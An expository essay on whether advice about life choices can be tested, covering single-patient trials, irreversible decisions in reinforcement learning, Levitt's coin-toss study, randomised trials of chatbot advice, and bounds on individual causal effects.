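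SAMSON also tested a narrower claim than "take a statin, it is best for you". It could show whether the drug made a patient ache, because aches come and go. But patients take statins to prevent a heart attack that may be fifteen years away, and no patient can live those fifteen years both with and without the drug. To judge whether it will prevent a heart attack, they still depend on averages from other people.

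### What would fail for a marriage or a move abroad

*Personalized Oncology* (2025) shows how easily the conditions can fail, even within medicine. It analyses single-patient data from a treatment to which doctors had added the cancer drug fulvestrant. Effects of the earlier period carried over into the next, and a tumour's size at one scan influences its size at the following one. The analysis concludes that comparing measurements before and after the change is not enough to identify the drug's effect, and it models the whole sequence instead. It also lists trends over time and changing outside causes as threats.

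Marriage would run into all of these problems. Periods measured in months would be far too short, since many effects of a marriage take years to appear. There would be no equivalent of the empty bottle, because a person who separates does not become someone who never married. The couple would also know whether they were married. Expectation produced most of the statin symptoms, and in a marriage nothing like a placebo could separate the effect of the couple's expectations from the effect of the partner.

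A random schedule would also change what is being tested. Two people who know they will be separated in April are not married in the sense the adviser meant. Couples buy houses, have children and turn down jobs in other cities because they expect to stay together, and much of the good or harm of marriage comes from these decisions, so a trial marriage is a different option with its own potential outcome. The other spouse would also remember the first period and may well refuse to come back for the second.

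People can partly try out emigration. Someone who spends a winter in Norway will learn whether they can stand the dark. But a visitor who keeps a flat and a job at home has less reason to learn the language or make close friends, so the visit may make emigration look worse than it would be. A longer stay gives a fairer picture, but the life at home changes or disappears in the meantime. People also tend to return at a low point. If they then feel better, they may credit the return for a recovery that would have happened abroad.

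There is a further difference between these choices and a daily tablet. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) writes the effect for person i at time t as

τₜ,ᵢ = Yₜ,ᵢ(1) − Yₜ,ᵢ(0),

where 1 and 0 stand for having and not having the treatment. Averaging this over many people at one time is not the same as averaging it over many times for one person. The second average is the one that a single-patient trial estimates, and it suits a patient who will take the tablet month after month. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) requires the relationships behind the outcome to stay stable over time before such an average can answer questions about a recurring effect. It recommends statistical tests for drift, while noting that some of the assumptions cannot be tested. But someone deciding whether to emigrate at 34 wants τₜ,ᵢ for one person and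 one date, with no average at all. Even a perfectly run series of later moves would answer a different question.

### Two doors

Some first steps leave no chance of even an imperfect second try. A short proof shows how much this can cost.

A person stands before two doors, each of which locks behind whoever goes through it. Behind one, every day is worth 1, and behind the other, every day is worth 0. This continues for m days. In world A the good door is on the left, and in world B it is on the right. The person has no clue which world they are in. Let p be their probability of choosing left, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and let the loss be the difference between what they get and what the good door would have given them. Then

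expected loss in world A = (1 − p)m,

expected loss in world B = pm.

The expected losses in the two worlds add up to m, the maximum loss, so whatever p is, at least one of them is m/2 or more. Tossing a coin gives exactly m/2 in both worlds, and no other rule has a better worst case. Being a fast learner doesn't help, because the choice has already been made by the time there is anything to learn.

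If the doors did not lock, the person could try the left one for a day and switch if it was bad, losing at most one day. With the locks, the worst-case expected loss over ten years (about 3,650 days) is at least 1,825 days.

Most real steps can be partly undone, so they fall between a locked door and an open one. If someone who picks the wrong door loses s days getting back out, the same argument with s in place of m gives a worst-case loss of at least s/2. For example, someone who hates nursing can leave, and if they would lose two good years retraining and starting again, the bound is one year instead of five. If the person believes with probability q that the good door is on the left, choosing the likelier door reduces their expected loss to m times the smaller of q and 1 − q. An adviser who knows which door is good can remove the loss completely. Advice can therefore be most useful when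 the recipient is least able to test it by trying the alternatives.

The puzzle is easier than life in one respect. The person knows that one door is good and the other bad, so looking behind the left door also reveals what is behind the right. Suppose instead that each day is worth 0.7 behind the left door and either 0.6 or 0.8 behind the right. Someone who goes left gets 0.7 a day for as long as the game lasts and never finds out whether that was best. The office worker with an average of 7.1 is in much the same position.

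### Traps in learning theory

The argument is well known in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards by trial and error. Marcus Hutter gave it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, with an example where the first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 ever after, or to "hell", with a reward of 0. The example shows that no single learner can do nearly as well in every environment as a specialist that knew the environment from the start, which Hutter had hoped was possible. He also suggested a more lenient measure that counts the wrong first action as one mistake instead of a lifetime of lost reward, because it is unfair to blame someone heavily for a wrong decision when they lacked the information to make the right one. This is close to judging advice on the before-the-fact reading.

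*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, calls the loss "regret" and describes how it grows over time. Whichever action the learner takes, its regret grows in proportion to m in one of the two worlds. But when a learner can keep choosing among k slot machines with random payouts, the unavoidable worst-case regret grows only about as fast as √(km), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Irreversible steps also lead to proportional growth in more practical problems. *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) constructs two cases in which any policy without the right prior information has a worst-case regret that grows in proportion to the length of the problem.

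One response is to lower the standard. A learner is "asymptotically optimal" if it eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Leike points out that this gives the learner no reason to avoid traps. To be sure of learning the best behaviour, it has to explore every trap in case there is a reward inside, and once it is caught, all actions are equally bad and so equally "optimal". *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) notes that an agent meets the standard even if it destroys itself at the first step and gets a reward of 0 from then on. An adviser who told someone behind the wrong door "you are making the best of things now" would be using a similar test.

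A learner who cannot start over can still succeed with an extra assumption about the world or about the help available. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts these assumptions into three kinds, which are that errors are recoverable, that the learner has prior knowledge, and that outside help is available.

The usual approach is to assume that every error is recoverable. Leike's version compares a learner that has behaved as badly as possible up to some date with one that has behaved perfectly, and requires the difference in what they can still achieve to shrink to zero as the date moves later. Under that condition, and with suitable weights on future rewards, a learner whose behaviour becomes optimal on average also has average regret that falls to zero. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with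 Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) adds that recoverability alone is not enough for finding the best behaviour. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) lists kinds of problem in which a learner can succeed, including slot machines, repeated games and certain processes in which every state remains reachable. All these guarantees concern the long run, but a worker of 34 has perhaps three or four decades of work left. They may get to choose a career only three times, so it matters how many options the first choice leaves open.

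Prior knowledge works if the learner is told in advance which actions are catastrophic, or knows at least one safe course of action. A person can often get this much from common sense, but it only rules out the worst options and doesn't rank the others.

Outside help means a mentor the learner can ask. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that in general a learner must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. They also showed that, under certain conditions, the learner can ask less and less often if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended this to learners that also aim for high rewards. Their learner asks when a situation is unlike any it has met, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Over time, its average reward approaches the mentor's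 and it rarely asks for help.

That result compares the learner with the mentor, who may not be acting optimally. A recipient who learned this way would do about as well as the adviser would have done in their place, and still would not know whether something else would have been better. Plaut and colleagues cite one earlier result, by Kosoy in 2019, in which the learner can surpass a mediocre mentor and approach the best possible reward, but only if the mentor never takes an unsafe action and sometimes takes the best one. A recipient would need to know, before acting on the advice, that their adviser meets both conditions.

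## What randomised trials of advice show

One worker cannot live through both outcomes, so a randomised trial compares two groups of workers. Suppose a careers service recruits 2,000 office workers, and a computer picks half of them at random. Advisers tell that half to retrain as nurses and give the other half no advice. Ten years later, the service compares the average life satisfaction of the two groups.

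If the workers had decided for themselves whether to see an adviser, those who went might have been unhappier in their jobs or more willing to take risks, and their next ten years might have differed from the other workers' even without the advice. Choosing at random who sees an adviser gives both groups about the same mix of temperaments, talents and illnesses, including any that nobody thought to measure. The average of the group without advice is therefore a good estimate of what the advised group would have averaged without it. This is Holland's "statistical" solution, which supplies the missing comparison for the group as a whole.

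### Being advised and following the advice

The comparison shows the effect of being advised to retrain, which is different from the effect of retraining. Some advised workers will stay where they are, and some of the others will retrain without any prompting. Suppose there are three types of worker, with these average scores:

| Type of worker | Share | Score if advised | Score if not advised |
|---|---|---|---|
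| Retrains either way | 10% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrains only if advised | 20% | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Never retrains | 70% | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| All workers | 100% | 6.52 | 6.62 |

The advice left the workers who retrained because of it half a point worse off on average. Yet within the advised group, the workers who retrain average 6.8 and those who don't average 6.4, which makes the advice seem worth 0.4 points to anyone who takes it. The retrained workers look happier because a third of them wanted to be nurses anyway and did very well at it.

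Comparing everyone in one group with everyone in the other avoids this mistake. The difference of −0.10 is the average effect of being advised, which researchers call the intention-to-treat effect. Two of the three types score the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the 20% whom the advice swayed. The effect of retraining on them must be −0.10 / 0.20 = −0.5.

This calculation is called the Wald ratio. Let Z be 1 for workers who get the advice and 0 for the others, let A be 1 for workers who retrain and 0 for the rest, and let Y be satisfaction. Then the ratio is

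(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0]).

The ratio applies only to people whose action depends on the recommendation, not to the born nurses or the 70% who would never go. No one can tell exactly which people the ratio applies to, because an advised worker who retrains might have done so anyway.

The ratio is valid only if the advice affects satisfaction solely by changing what people do. If workers who ignore the advice spend years wondering about the career they turned down, their regret affects the numerator, and dividing by 0.20 multiplies that effect by five. The calculation also assumes that nobody would retrain only if they were not advised to. Finally, advising one worker must not affect another, as it would if advised workers took all the places on the nursing course.

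A careers service deciding whether to advise everyone needs the −0.10 estimate, but the −0.5 estimate is more useful to a worker who is wavering, because it applies to people who were also wavering.

### Levitt's coin toss

Steven Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, used this method on real decisions. In January 2013 he opened a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a simulated coin. He recruited them through his Freakonomics podcast and blog, other websites, and articles in the Financial Times and Forbes. Visitors chose a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", and answered a short survey before the toss. Heads meant they should make the change within two months, and tails meant they should leave things as they were for at least that long. The site collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, and Levitt surveyed the participants again after two and six months.

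Many people obeyed the coin. At two months, about 63% of those who replied had done what it recommended, compared with the 50% he would expect if the coin had no influence. Its influence was weaker on decisions that outside raters considered important, such as leaving a job or a partner. The table gives Levitt's results for happiness on a ten-point scale, with standard errors in brackets:

| Decisions and time of survey | Extra chance of changing after heads | Happiness of changers minus non-changers | Instrumental estimate |
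|---|---|---|---|
| Important, two months | 11.1 points | 0.78 (0.07) | 0.55 (0.50) |
| Important, six months | 11.2 points | 1.01 (0.08) | 2.15 (0.65) |
| Less important, two months | 36.4 points | 0.21 (0.05) | −0.07 (0.12) |
| Less important, six months | 29.5 points | 0.19 (0.06) | −0.08 (0.19) |

The instrumental estimate is the Wald ratio adjusted for characteristics such as age and income. For important decisions at six months, it implies that people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier than those who got tails. Dividing this by 0.112 gives the estimate of 2.15, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.4. At two months, the interval includes zero. For less important decisions, changers were happier than non-changers at both surveys, but comparing people by coin toss provides no evidence that changing made them happier.

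Levitt points out that, under standard economic theory, people who are truly torn between two options should do equally well on average with either. He concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes. In a press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), he goes further, suggesting that "we would all be better off if we did more quitting".

"All" is too broad, because the estimate describes only people who could not decide and were willing to let a coin sway them. It is not evidence about whether divorce would benefit someone who is content in their marriage. Participants also tended to be young, male and highly educated, and many were Freakonomics fans.

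The results for single questions are much less certain. At six months, the instrumental estimate was 5.20 points for quitting a job, 2.70 for breaking up and 0.01 for going back to school. Going back to school is the closest to the office worker's retraining, but the standard error of its estimate was 1.28, so it could have helped or hurt. Many of the people who went back would also still have been students at six months.

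An effect of 5.20 points from leaving a job is hard to believe, because it is more than half the length of the scale. Heads raised the rate of quitting by only 7 percentage points, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. The extreme case is "Should I move?" at two months, where the coin had almost no influence and the estimate was 56 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 451.

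Even the pooled result for important decisions has this weakness. Dividing by 0.112 multiplies the numerator by about nine, so if tails lowered happiness by 0.1 points in some other way, perhaps because people who wanted to leave felt trapped by the result, the estimate would be about 0.9 points too high.

Such trials also need far more people when the advice has little influence. If everyone followed the coin toss, about 392 people per group would again be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If only 11.2% change course because of it, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.0224 standard deviations, and the trial needs about 31,000 people per group.

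Levitt's study also lost many participants. The six-month estimate includes only 2,874 of the 8,026 coin tosses on important decisions, or 36%. Some of the missing people never received the second survey because the study ended first. The loss would distort the estimate if, for example, happy people were especially likely to reply after heads and unhappy people after tails.

To check for this, Levitt used reports from friends and relatives, whom about 30% of participants had named before the toss (*Heads or Tails*, working paper, Levitt 2016). Among participants whose friends rated them happier than average, 77% answered the six-month survey after heads and 75% after tails. Among the less happy, the figures were 66% and 63%. These figures are reassuring, but they cover only participants whose friends replied. Levitt could not check the main result by substituting the friends' happiness ratings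 for the participants' own, because the standard error would have been nearly three points.

He found that people who had followed the coin were more likely to reply. He calculated that this could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on behaviour.

The working paper and the published 2021 article give the same happiness estimates. The article sometimes calls the happiness scale seven-point, but averages of around 7 make sense only on the working paper's 1-to-10 scale. The article adds questions about the decision itself. Two months after the toss, people whom the coin had led to change were more likely to say they had decided correctly. This was true even for less important decisions, where their happiness had not risen.

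### A trial of personal advice from a chatbot

The coin tosses in Levitt's study did not depend on people's circumstances, so the study compares "change" with "stay" and does not test anyone's skill in choosing between them for a particular person. To test an adviser, researchers can randomly assign people to talk to that adviser or do something else, and let the adviser's recommendations vary from person to person.

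*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to nine groups. Everyone had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2024. In eight groups, participants discussed their health, career or relationships. These groups covered every combination of three variations in the model's instructions: whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they included personal details about the participant. The ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies or interests.

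About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, against 59.5% in the control group. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety and other matters into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the control group. At the follow-up the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04), so there was no sign that the personal advice did more good than a chat about hobbies.

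Without a control group, the researchers would have seen what looked like proof that the advice worked. Three quarters of people in the advice groups followed the advice. At the follow-up, people rated on a five-point scale whether it had made them feel better, and followers gave ratings about one point higher than non-followers. The followers' well-being had also improved by 0.11 more.

But the same pattern appeared in the control group, who had talked about gardening or guitars. The gap in ratings between followers and non-followers was 0.98 points in the control group and 1.00 in the advice groups, and the gap in well-being was, if anything, larger in the control group, at 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some may also report both because they think the researchers expect it. Or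 acting on any suggestion, even one about a hobby, may do people good.

The control group also helps avoid the opposite mistake of blaming the chatbot when participants get worse. Around 6 to 8% of participants in every group, including the control group, got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety.

The Wald ratio cannot estimate the effect of following personal advice from these results. Dividing the −0.02 by the 16-point difference in following would treat "following" as the same action in both groups. But one participant may have had a difficult talk with a spouse, while another may have bought a better paintbrush. The conversations also affected mood directly, as the scores immediately afterwards show.

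The trial made a narrow comparison between personal advice and a pleasant chat that included some tips, since the control chatbot made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. Every participant had exactly one conversation, so there was no group without one. The model was already over a year old, and the researchers filtered out replies that might be harmful, so the result may not apply to newer or unfiltered systems. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice. The follow-up period of two to three weeks was far too short to judge a change of career, though it was long enough to notice the benefit of an earlier bedtime.

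Finding no average difference does not show that the chatbot gave poor advice. Good advice to some people and bad advice to others could cancel out. The chatbot could even have recommended the best option to everyone, if the advantage was too small to measure or had not yet appeared.

### A hospital trial with records as well as ratings

Some trials measure outcomes that do not depend on what recipients say. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial conducted in June 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. When patients booked an appointment online, the system randomly offered half of them a chatbot to consult about their symptoms before seeing the doctor. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits. Patients offered the chatbot used it before 17.1% of their visits.

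The chatbot attached warnings to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without any warning 94.5% of the time. In line with this advice, hospital records show that the offer reduced the share of visits with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%.

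These are the effects of offering the chatbot. Chen and colleagues also estimate that using it reduced prescriptions by 27 points and increased tests by 16 points. These estimates are much larger because only about one offer in six led to any use. They apply to patients who use a chatbot when a hospital offers one, and these patients were more often young, male and employed than those who ignored the offer.

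The researchers also checked whether advice to one patient affected the care of others. They chose a third of the doctors at random and did not offer the chatbot to any of their patients. Patients who were not offered the chatbot received similar treatment whether or not their doctor also saw patients who were, so the doctors do not seem to have changed their habits.

The trial also surveyed patients, and 84% of the chatbot users who answered called the chatbot very helpful. But among patients randomly offered the chatbot, 83.3% were very satisfied with their visit, compared with about 86% of the others, a difference that may be due to chance. A smaller share also intended to follow the doctor's recommendations fully (84.5% against 90%). The records show no clear difference between the groups in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests. Only 13% of patients answered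 the survey, and those offered the chatbot answered less often, so the records are stronger evidence of what patients did.

Even with good records, it is unclear whether patients were better off. Fewer prescriptions are an improvement if doctors were prescribing too much, but not if a patient needed the medicine. Patients who had the offer were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. That estimate is only marginally significant, and they may have stayed away because they had recovered or because they felt less need to see a doctor. Chen and colleagues do not claim to know whether the overall effect was good.

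### What a successful trial would validate

Suppose the advised group in the careers service's trial had ended up happier. The service would then have evidence for a rule such as "give this advice to people like these". That evidence would come from one comparison, using one measure over one period, and a different comparison, measure or period could give a different result.

In the GPT-4o trial, whether personalisation appeared to help depended on the comparison group. At the follow-up, participants whose chatbot had their personal details scored 0.05 higher on well-being than those whose chatbot lacked them. A company could truthfully advertise this as a benefit of personalised advice, but the personalised groups had no measurable advantage over the people who had talked about hobbies.

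Results can also change with time. Levitt found a clear gain in happiness from important changes at six months but not at two months. When Chen and colleagues looked at visits by the same patients three to six months after the hospital trial, the reduction in prescriptions had disappeared, while a smaller increase in testing seemed to remain. A trial of the office worker's advice would need the full ten years, by which time the nursing profession and the adviser may both have changed.

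Testing whether retraining is best would also take more than two groups. The service would have to randomly advise some workers to retrain, some to stay and some to change employer. The result for the last group would be hard to interpret because new employers differ, and the average would combine jobs under good managers with jobs under bad ones. Levitt left questions such as "Should I attend college A or college B?" out of his happiness analysis for a similar reason, since the colleges differed from person to person.

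## Why a result for many people does not settle what is best for one

Suppose the careers service runs a perfect trial. It recruits a million office workers and picks half at random to retrain as nurses, while the other half change employer. Everyone follows their assignment and answers the service's survey ten years later. A decade counts as good if the worker's satisfaction averages at least 7. Of those who retrained, 60% had a good decade, compared with 40% of those who changed employer. Retraining is better on average, but the service still doesn't know how many workers would have done better with a new employer.

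### What the percentages leave open

If each worker has a fixed potential outcome under each option, there are four types of worker. Let b be the share who have a good decade only if they retrain, h the share who have one only if they change employer, s the share who have one either way, and n the share who have a bad decade either way. The trial gives two totals:

b + s = 0.6,

h + s = 0.4.

Subtracting the second from the first gives b − h = 0.2. Since h cannot be negative, b is at least 0.2. Since s cannot be negative, b is at most 0.6 and h at most 0.4. So

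0.2 ≤ b ≤ 0.6 and 0 ≤ h ≤ 0.4.

Each of these populations would produce the same trial result:

| Population | Only retraining works | Only changing employer works | Both work | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible b | 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| The two outcomes are unrelated | 36% | 16% | 24% | 24% |
| Highest possible b | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

If all that matters is whether the decade is good, "retraining is at least as good for you as changing employer" is false only for the workers in the second column of percentages, so it is true for somewhere between 60% and 100% of all the workers. On a finer scale it could be false for more, since a worker whose decade would rate 7.1 as a nurse and 7.4 at another employer counts here as having a good decade either way.

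Someone who retrained as a nurse and had a bad decade might ask whether changing employer would have worked. The 40% who fail as nurses consist of people who would have done well with a new employer (h) and people who would have done badly either way (n). The trial result is consistent with h being any share of that 40%, from none to all, so it puts no limit on the probability that this person should have changed employer.

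A larger trial would give more exact estimates of the ends of the range for b, but they would stay 40 points apart. Increasing each group from 500 workers to 500,000 would cut the margin of error on the 60% from about four percentage points to about 0.14. The trial would still record only one of each worker's two possible outcomes, so we could not tell from the data how the two are related. Every value of b between 0.2 and 0.6 would fit the data equally well.

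Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, give the general formula. If a proportion p do well under the first option and q under the second, then

max(0, p − q) ≤ b ≤ min(p, 1 − q).

The range shrinks to a single value only if one of the options leads to the same outcome for everyone. For example, if nobody who changed employer did well, b would be exactly 60%. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) calls such certainty "a most unusual state of affairs".

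According to *Problem of causal inference*, mainstream statistics has usually avoided the difficulty by assuming, without saying so, that a treatment has the same effect on everyone. The average effect would then be the effect on each person, which is conceivable if outcomes are measured on a scale from 0 to 10. But if outcomes are fixed and either good or bad, the effect on one person can only be +1, 0 or −1, so an average effect of 0.2 cannot be the effect on everyone.

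More options mean more combinations of outcomes to estimate. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) works through an educational example with four options and three possible outcomes, using both a trial and records of what people chose for themselves. The share of people who fit one particular pattern of outcomes across the four options could still be anything from 1.25% to 36.3%.

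### Smaller groups

An obvious response is to compare the worker with people who are more like them. Suppose half the workers in the trial had cared for a sick relative, and the results differed as follows:

| Workers | Good decade after retraining | Good decade after changing employer |
|---|---|---|
| Have cared for a sick relative | 90% | 30% |
| Have not | 30% | 50% |
| All | 60% | 40% |

The formula now puts b between 60% and 70% among the carers and between 0% and 30% among the others. Averaging the two groups gives 30% to 50% for the whole population, a range half as wide as before. More importantly for the adviser, the recommendation reverses for half the workers.

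But suppose our worker, who nursed a dying father, also has a bad back. Among workers with bad backs, 25% did well as nurses and 45% did well after changing employer. The worker belongs to both groups, as well as to those of 34-year-olds, eldest children and people who dislike early mornings, and each group has its own averages. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the reference-class problem. John Venn described it in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist.

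As groups are defined by more traits, they soon become too small to compare the options reliably. Twenty yes-or-no traits produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, more than the number of workers in the trial. With ten workers under each option, the estimate of a true 20-point difference has a standard error of about 22 points. The only group that matches the worker exactly contains that worker alone, who will take only one option, so the fundamental problem of causal inference applies again.

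Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, propose a rule much like Reichenbach's. They define a patient's "relevant features" as the largest set of measured traits for which the doctor can take it as known which treatment is better on average. This is sensible, but it won't always pick out one group. If a trial provides equally good evidence on carers and on people with bad backs, but included hardly any carers with bad backs, the rule does not determine which group's result to use for a patient who belongs to both.

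An average over many people can be a better guide to what is best for one person than that person's own data. Dawid and Senn describe a study that gave each volunteer two formulations of a drug, each of them twice, so the researchers could estimate how the formulations compared in each person. The researchers found no evidence that the comparison differed between people. The average over all the volunteers was therefore a better guide to any one of them than that volunteer's own noisy measurements.

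An adviser also has to decide which traits to ask about. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) shows that the traits that best predict how someone will fare are rarely those that show what would help. In its simplest model, a person does well only if two conditions hold, and an adviser can fix one of them. For a student, the conditions might be having enough time to study and knowing the calculus the course requires. If each condition fails independently a quarter of the time, 7 students in 16 will do badly. A perfect forecast would identify all seven. But three of them lack only time, three lack only calculus and one lacks both, so if all seven were offered a tutor, only three would go on to do well. A calculus test and a question about paid work would each predict less accurately, but they show which kind of help to offer.

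The same applies to the office worker. Cheerful people may be satisfied in any job. If so, a questionnaire about cheerfulness would predict the ten-year score well but give no reason to choose nursing over office work. An adviser can likewise have a good record of predicting how clients' lives will go and still know little about which option is best for them.

### Do individual effects matter for a decision?

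Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, and Philip Dawid, a statistician, disagree about whether advisers should try to estimate b and h. Mueller and Pearl consider a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If it also relieves pain, Mueller and Pearl argue, everyone would be happy to take it in the first case, but many people with mild pain would refuse it in the second.

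They also show that records of people's own choices can help to distinguish such cases. In their main example, a trial finds that 49% of patients survive with a drug and 21% survive without it, and the figures for men and women are practically identical. A survey then finds that 70% of each sex choose to take the drug when they are free to decide. Per 1,000 people, the survivors are:

| | Survivors if all take it (trial) | Survivors if none take it (trial) | Survivors among the 700 who choose it | Survivors among the 300 who avoid it |
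|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 490 | 210 | 490 | 210 |
| Women | 489 | 210 | 189 | 210 |

If all 1,000 men took the drug, 490 would survive. That many already survive among the men who choose it, so every man who avoids it would die if he took it. If none of the men took the drug, 210 would survive. That many already survive among the men who avoid it, so every man who chooses it would die without it. The drug would therefore save 490 men and kill 210, and the other 300 would die either way.

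Among women, everyone who would survive without the drug is again someone who avoids it. Of the 489 who would survive with it, only 189 choose it, so the other 300 must be the women who avoid it, all of whom would live if they took it. The drug saves 279 women and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take it without hesitation, while a man has a difficult decision to make.

Dawid and Senn think a man's decision is easy: he should take the drug, because his chance of surviving is 49% with it and 21% without it. Suppose a cautious doctor counted each death caused by the drug as three times as important as each life it saved. For every 1,000 men, the 210 deaths it caused would count as 630, which is more than the 490 lives it saved, so the doctor would withhold the drug from men. Only 210 men in 1,000 would then survive instead of 490, and Dawid and Senn find it "difficult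 to see how this could be regarded as ethical".

This is a strong reply for a man who only wants to survive, because the split between 490 saved and 210 killed does not change his chances. It also counters the painkiller example, in which a patient has a 10% chance of dying with or without the drug, so refusing it means more pain and the same risk. Someone who still refuses must care whether the drug or the disease kills them, as well as whether they die.

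But Mueller and Pearl's method does show that what a man wants can be excellent evidence about what will save him. In this example, 490 + 210 = 700 in 1,000 men survive when they decide for themselves, far more than if all of them took the drug. Dawid and Senn accept that a doctor who knows a patient's preference should use it, but they treat it as one more trait, like age, for estimating the expected outcome. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two approaches are closely connected here. Records of free choices improve decisions based on expected outcomes in exactly the cases where those records raise the minimum possible share of people harmed.

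*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl 2000) describes a patient, Mr B, who avoided a painkiller and survived his illness. Only 2 in 1,000 people who chose the drug died, so he thinks it is safe to start. But in a trial that assigned the drug at random, 16 in 1,000 people who got it died. The extra deaths must have been among people who, like him, would have avoided the drug if given the choice. Tian and Pearl calculate that his risk could be as high as 3.1%, about fifteen times his estimate. Dawid and Senn could give him the same warning, because he is known to have avoided the drug.

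All of this depends on the trial and the survey covering the same kind of people, and on the drug working the same way in both. Dawid and Senn doubt that these conditions often hold. They cite a trial of arthritis drugs with two parts that followed nearly identical plans at different centres. Patients in the two parts differed in important ways from the start, and results for the same drug differed between the parts. Mueller and Pearl's survey figures are also unusually convenient. With slightly different figures, Dawid and Senn find that the drug could save between 28% and 40% of patients and kill between 0% and 12%.

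### Harm relative to the option not taken

Some researchers defend the cautious doctor's approach, which they trace to the maxim "first, do no harm". The doctor judges a choice partly by what would have happened otherwise, and gives more weight to making someone worse off than to making someone better off. An adviser could reason the same way and hesitate to uproot a worker who would have been fine where they were.

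Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, test the idea on a player who must choose between two guns. One kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. The player should obviously take the second. But treat the result of each gun as already fixed and independent of the other. There is then a 6/42 chance that switching from the first gun to the second saves the player, and a 5/42 chance that it kills them. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved, the value of switching is

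½ × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21,

so the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil compare the roulette case with treating a snakebite. The current antidote fails for patients with one genetic condition, who are a sixth of the total, and a new antidote fails for patients with another, who are a seventh. The arithmetic is the same, but switching antidotes sacrifices particular people whom the old one would certainly have saved, so reluctance to switch makes more sense. In roulette, no player has a trait that determines whether the second gun kills them. Gelman and Mikhaeil therefore suggest giving each player a probability of survival under each gun and applying the extra weight to the difference between those probabilities. Switching then has a positive value, ½ × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84.

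With three or more options, counting harms can fail to produce a best option. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three ways of treating latent tuberculosis and rank the possible results from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Results | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
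| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

However patients' results under one treatment relate to their results under another, strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half. Yet no treatment does better than weak antibiotics for at least two thirds. A doctor who always switched to whichever treatment was more likely to help than harm could go in a circle, from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones and back to no treatment. Each patient may still have a best treatment. The circle arises because these comparisons count how many patients do better and ignore how much better they do.

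In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend counting what would have happened under the untaken option. They apply the same numbers as in the roulette example to a court, where 6/7 of defendants would avoid rearrest if the judge set cash bail and 5/6 would avoid it if released. A judge might reasonably choose release, because it is worse for the state to push someone into crime by detaining them than to fail to prevent a crime. They also prove that such preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including the one that forbids circles, provided the preferences rank complete descriptions that include the option taken and the outcomes of all the options. Circles can appear when someone looks only at the outcomes that actually occur.

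Preferences can be consistent and still not be usable. Koch and colleagues explain that data can determine the expected value of a choice in every population only if the value is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. With two options, any such additive rule ranks choices the same way as some ordinary rule that considers only the option taken and its result. So a "do no harm" rule that changes the choice between two options needs information that no trial can supply. With three or more options, additive rules can lead to recommendations that differ from those of ordinary rules. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applies additive rules to bail decisions in Utah, where judges choose among four options.

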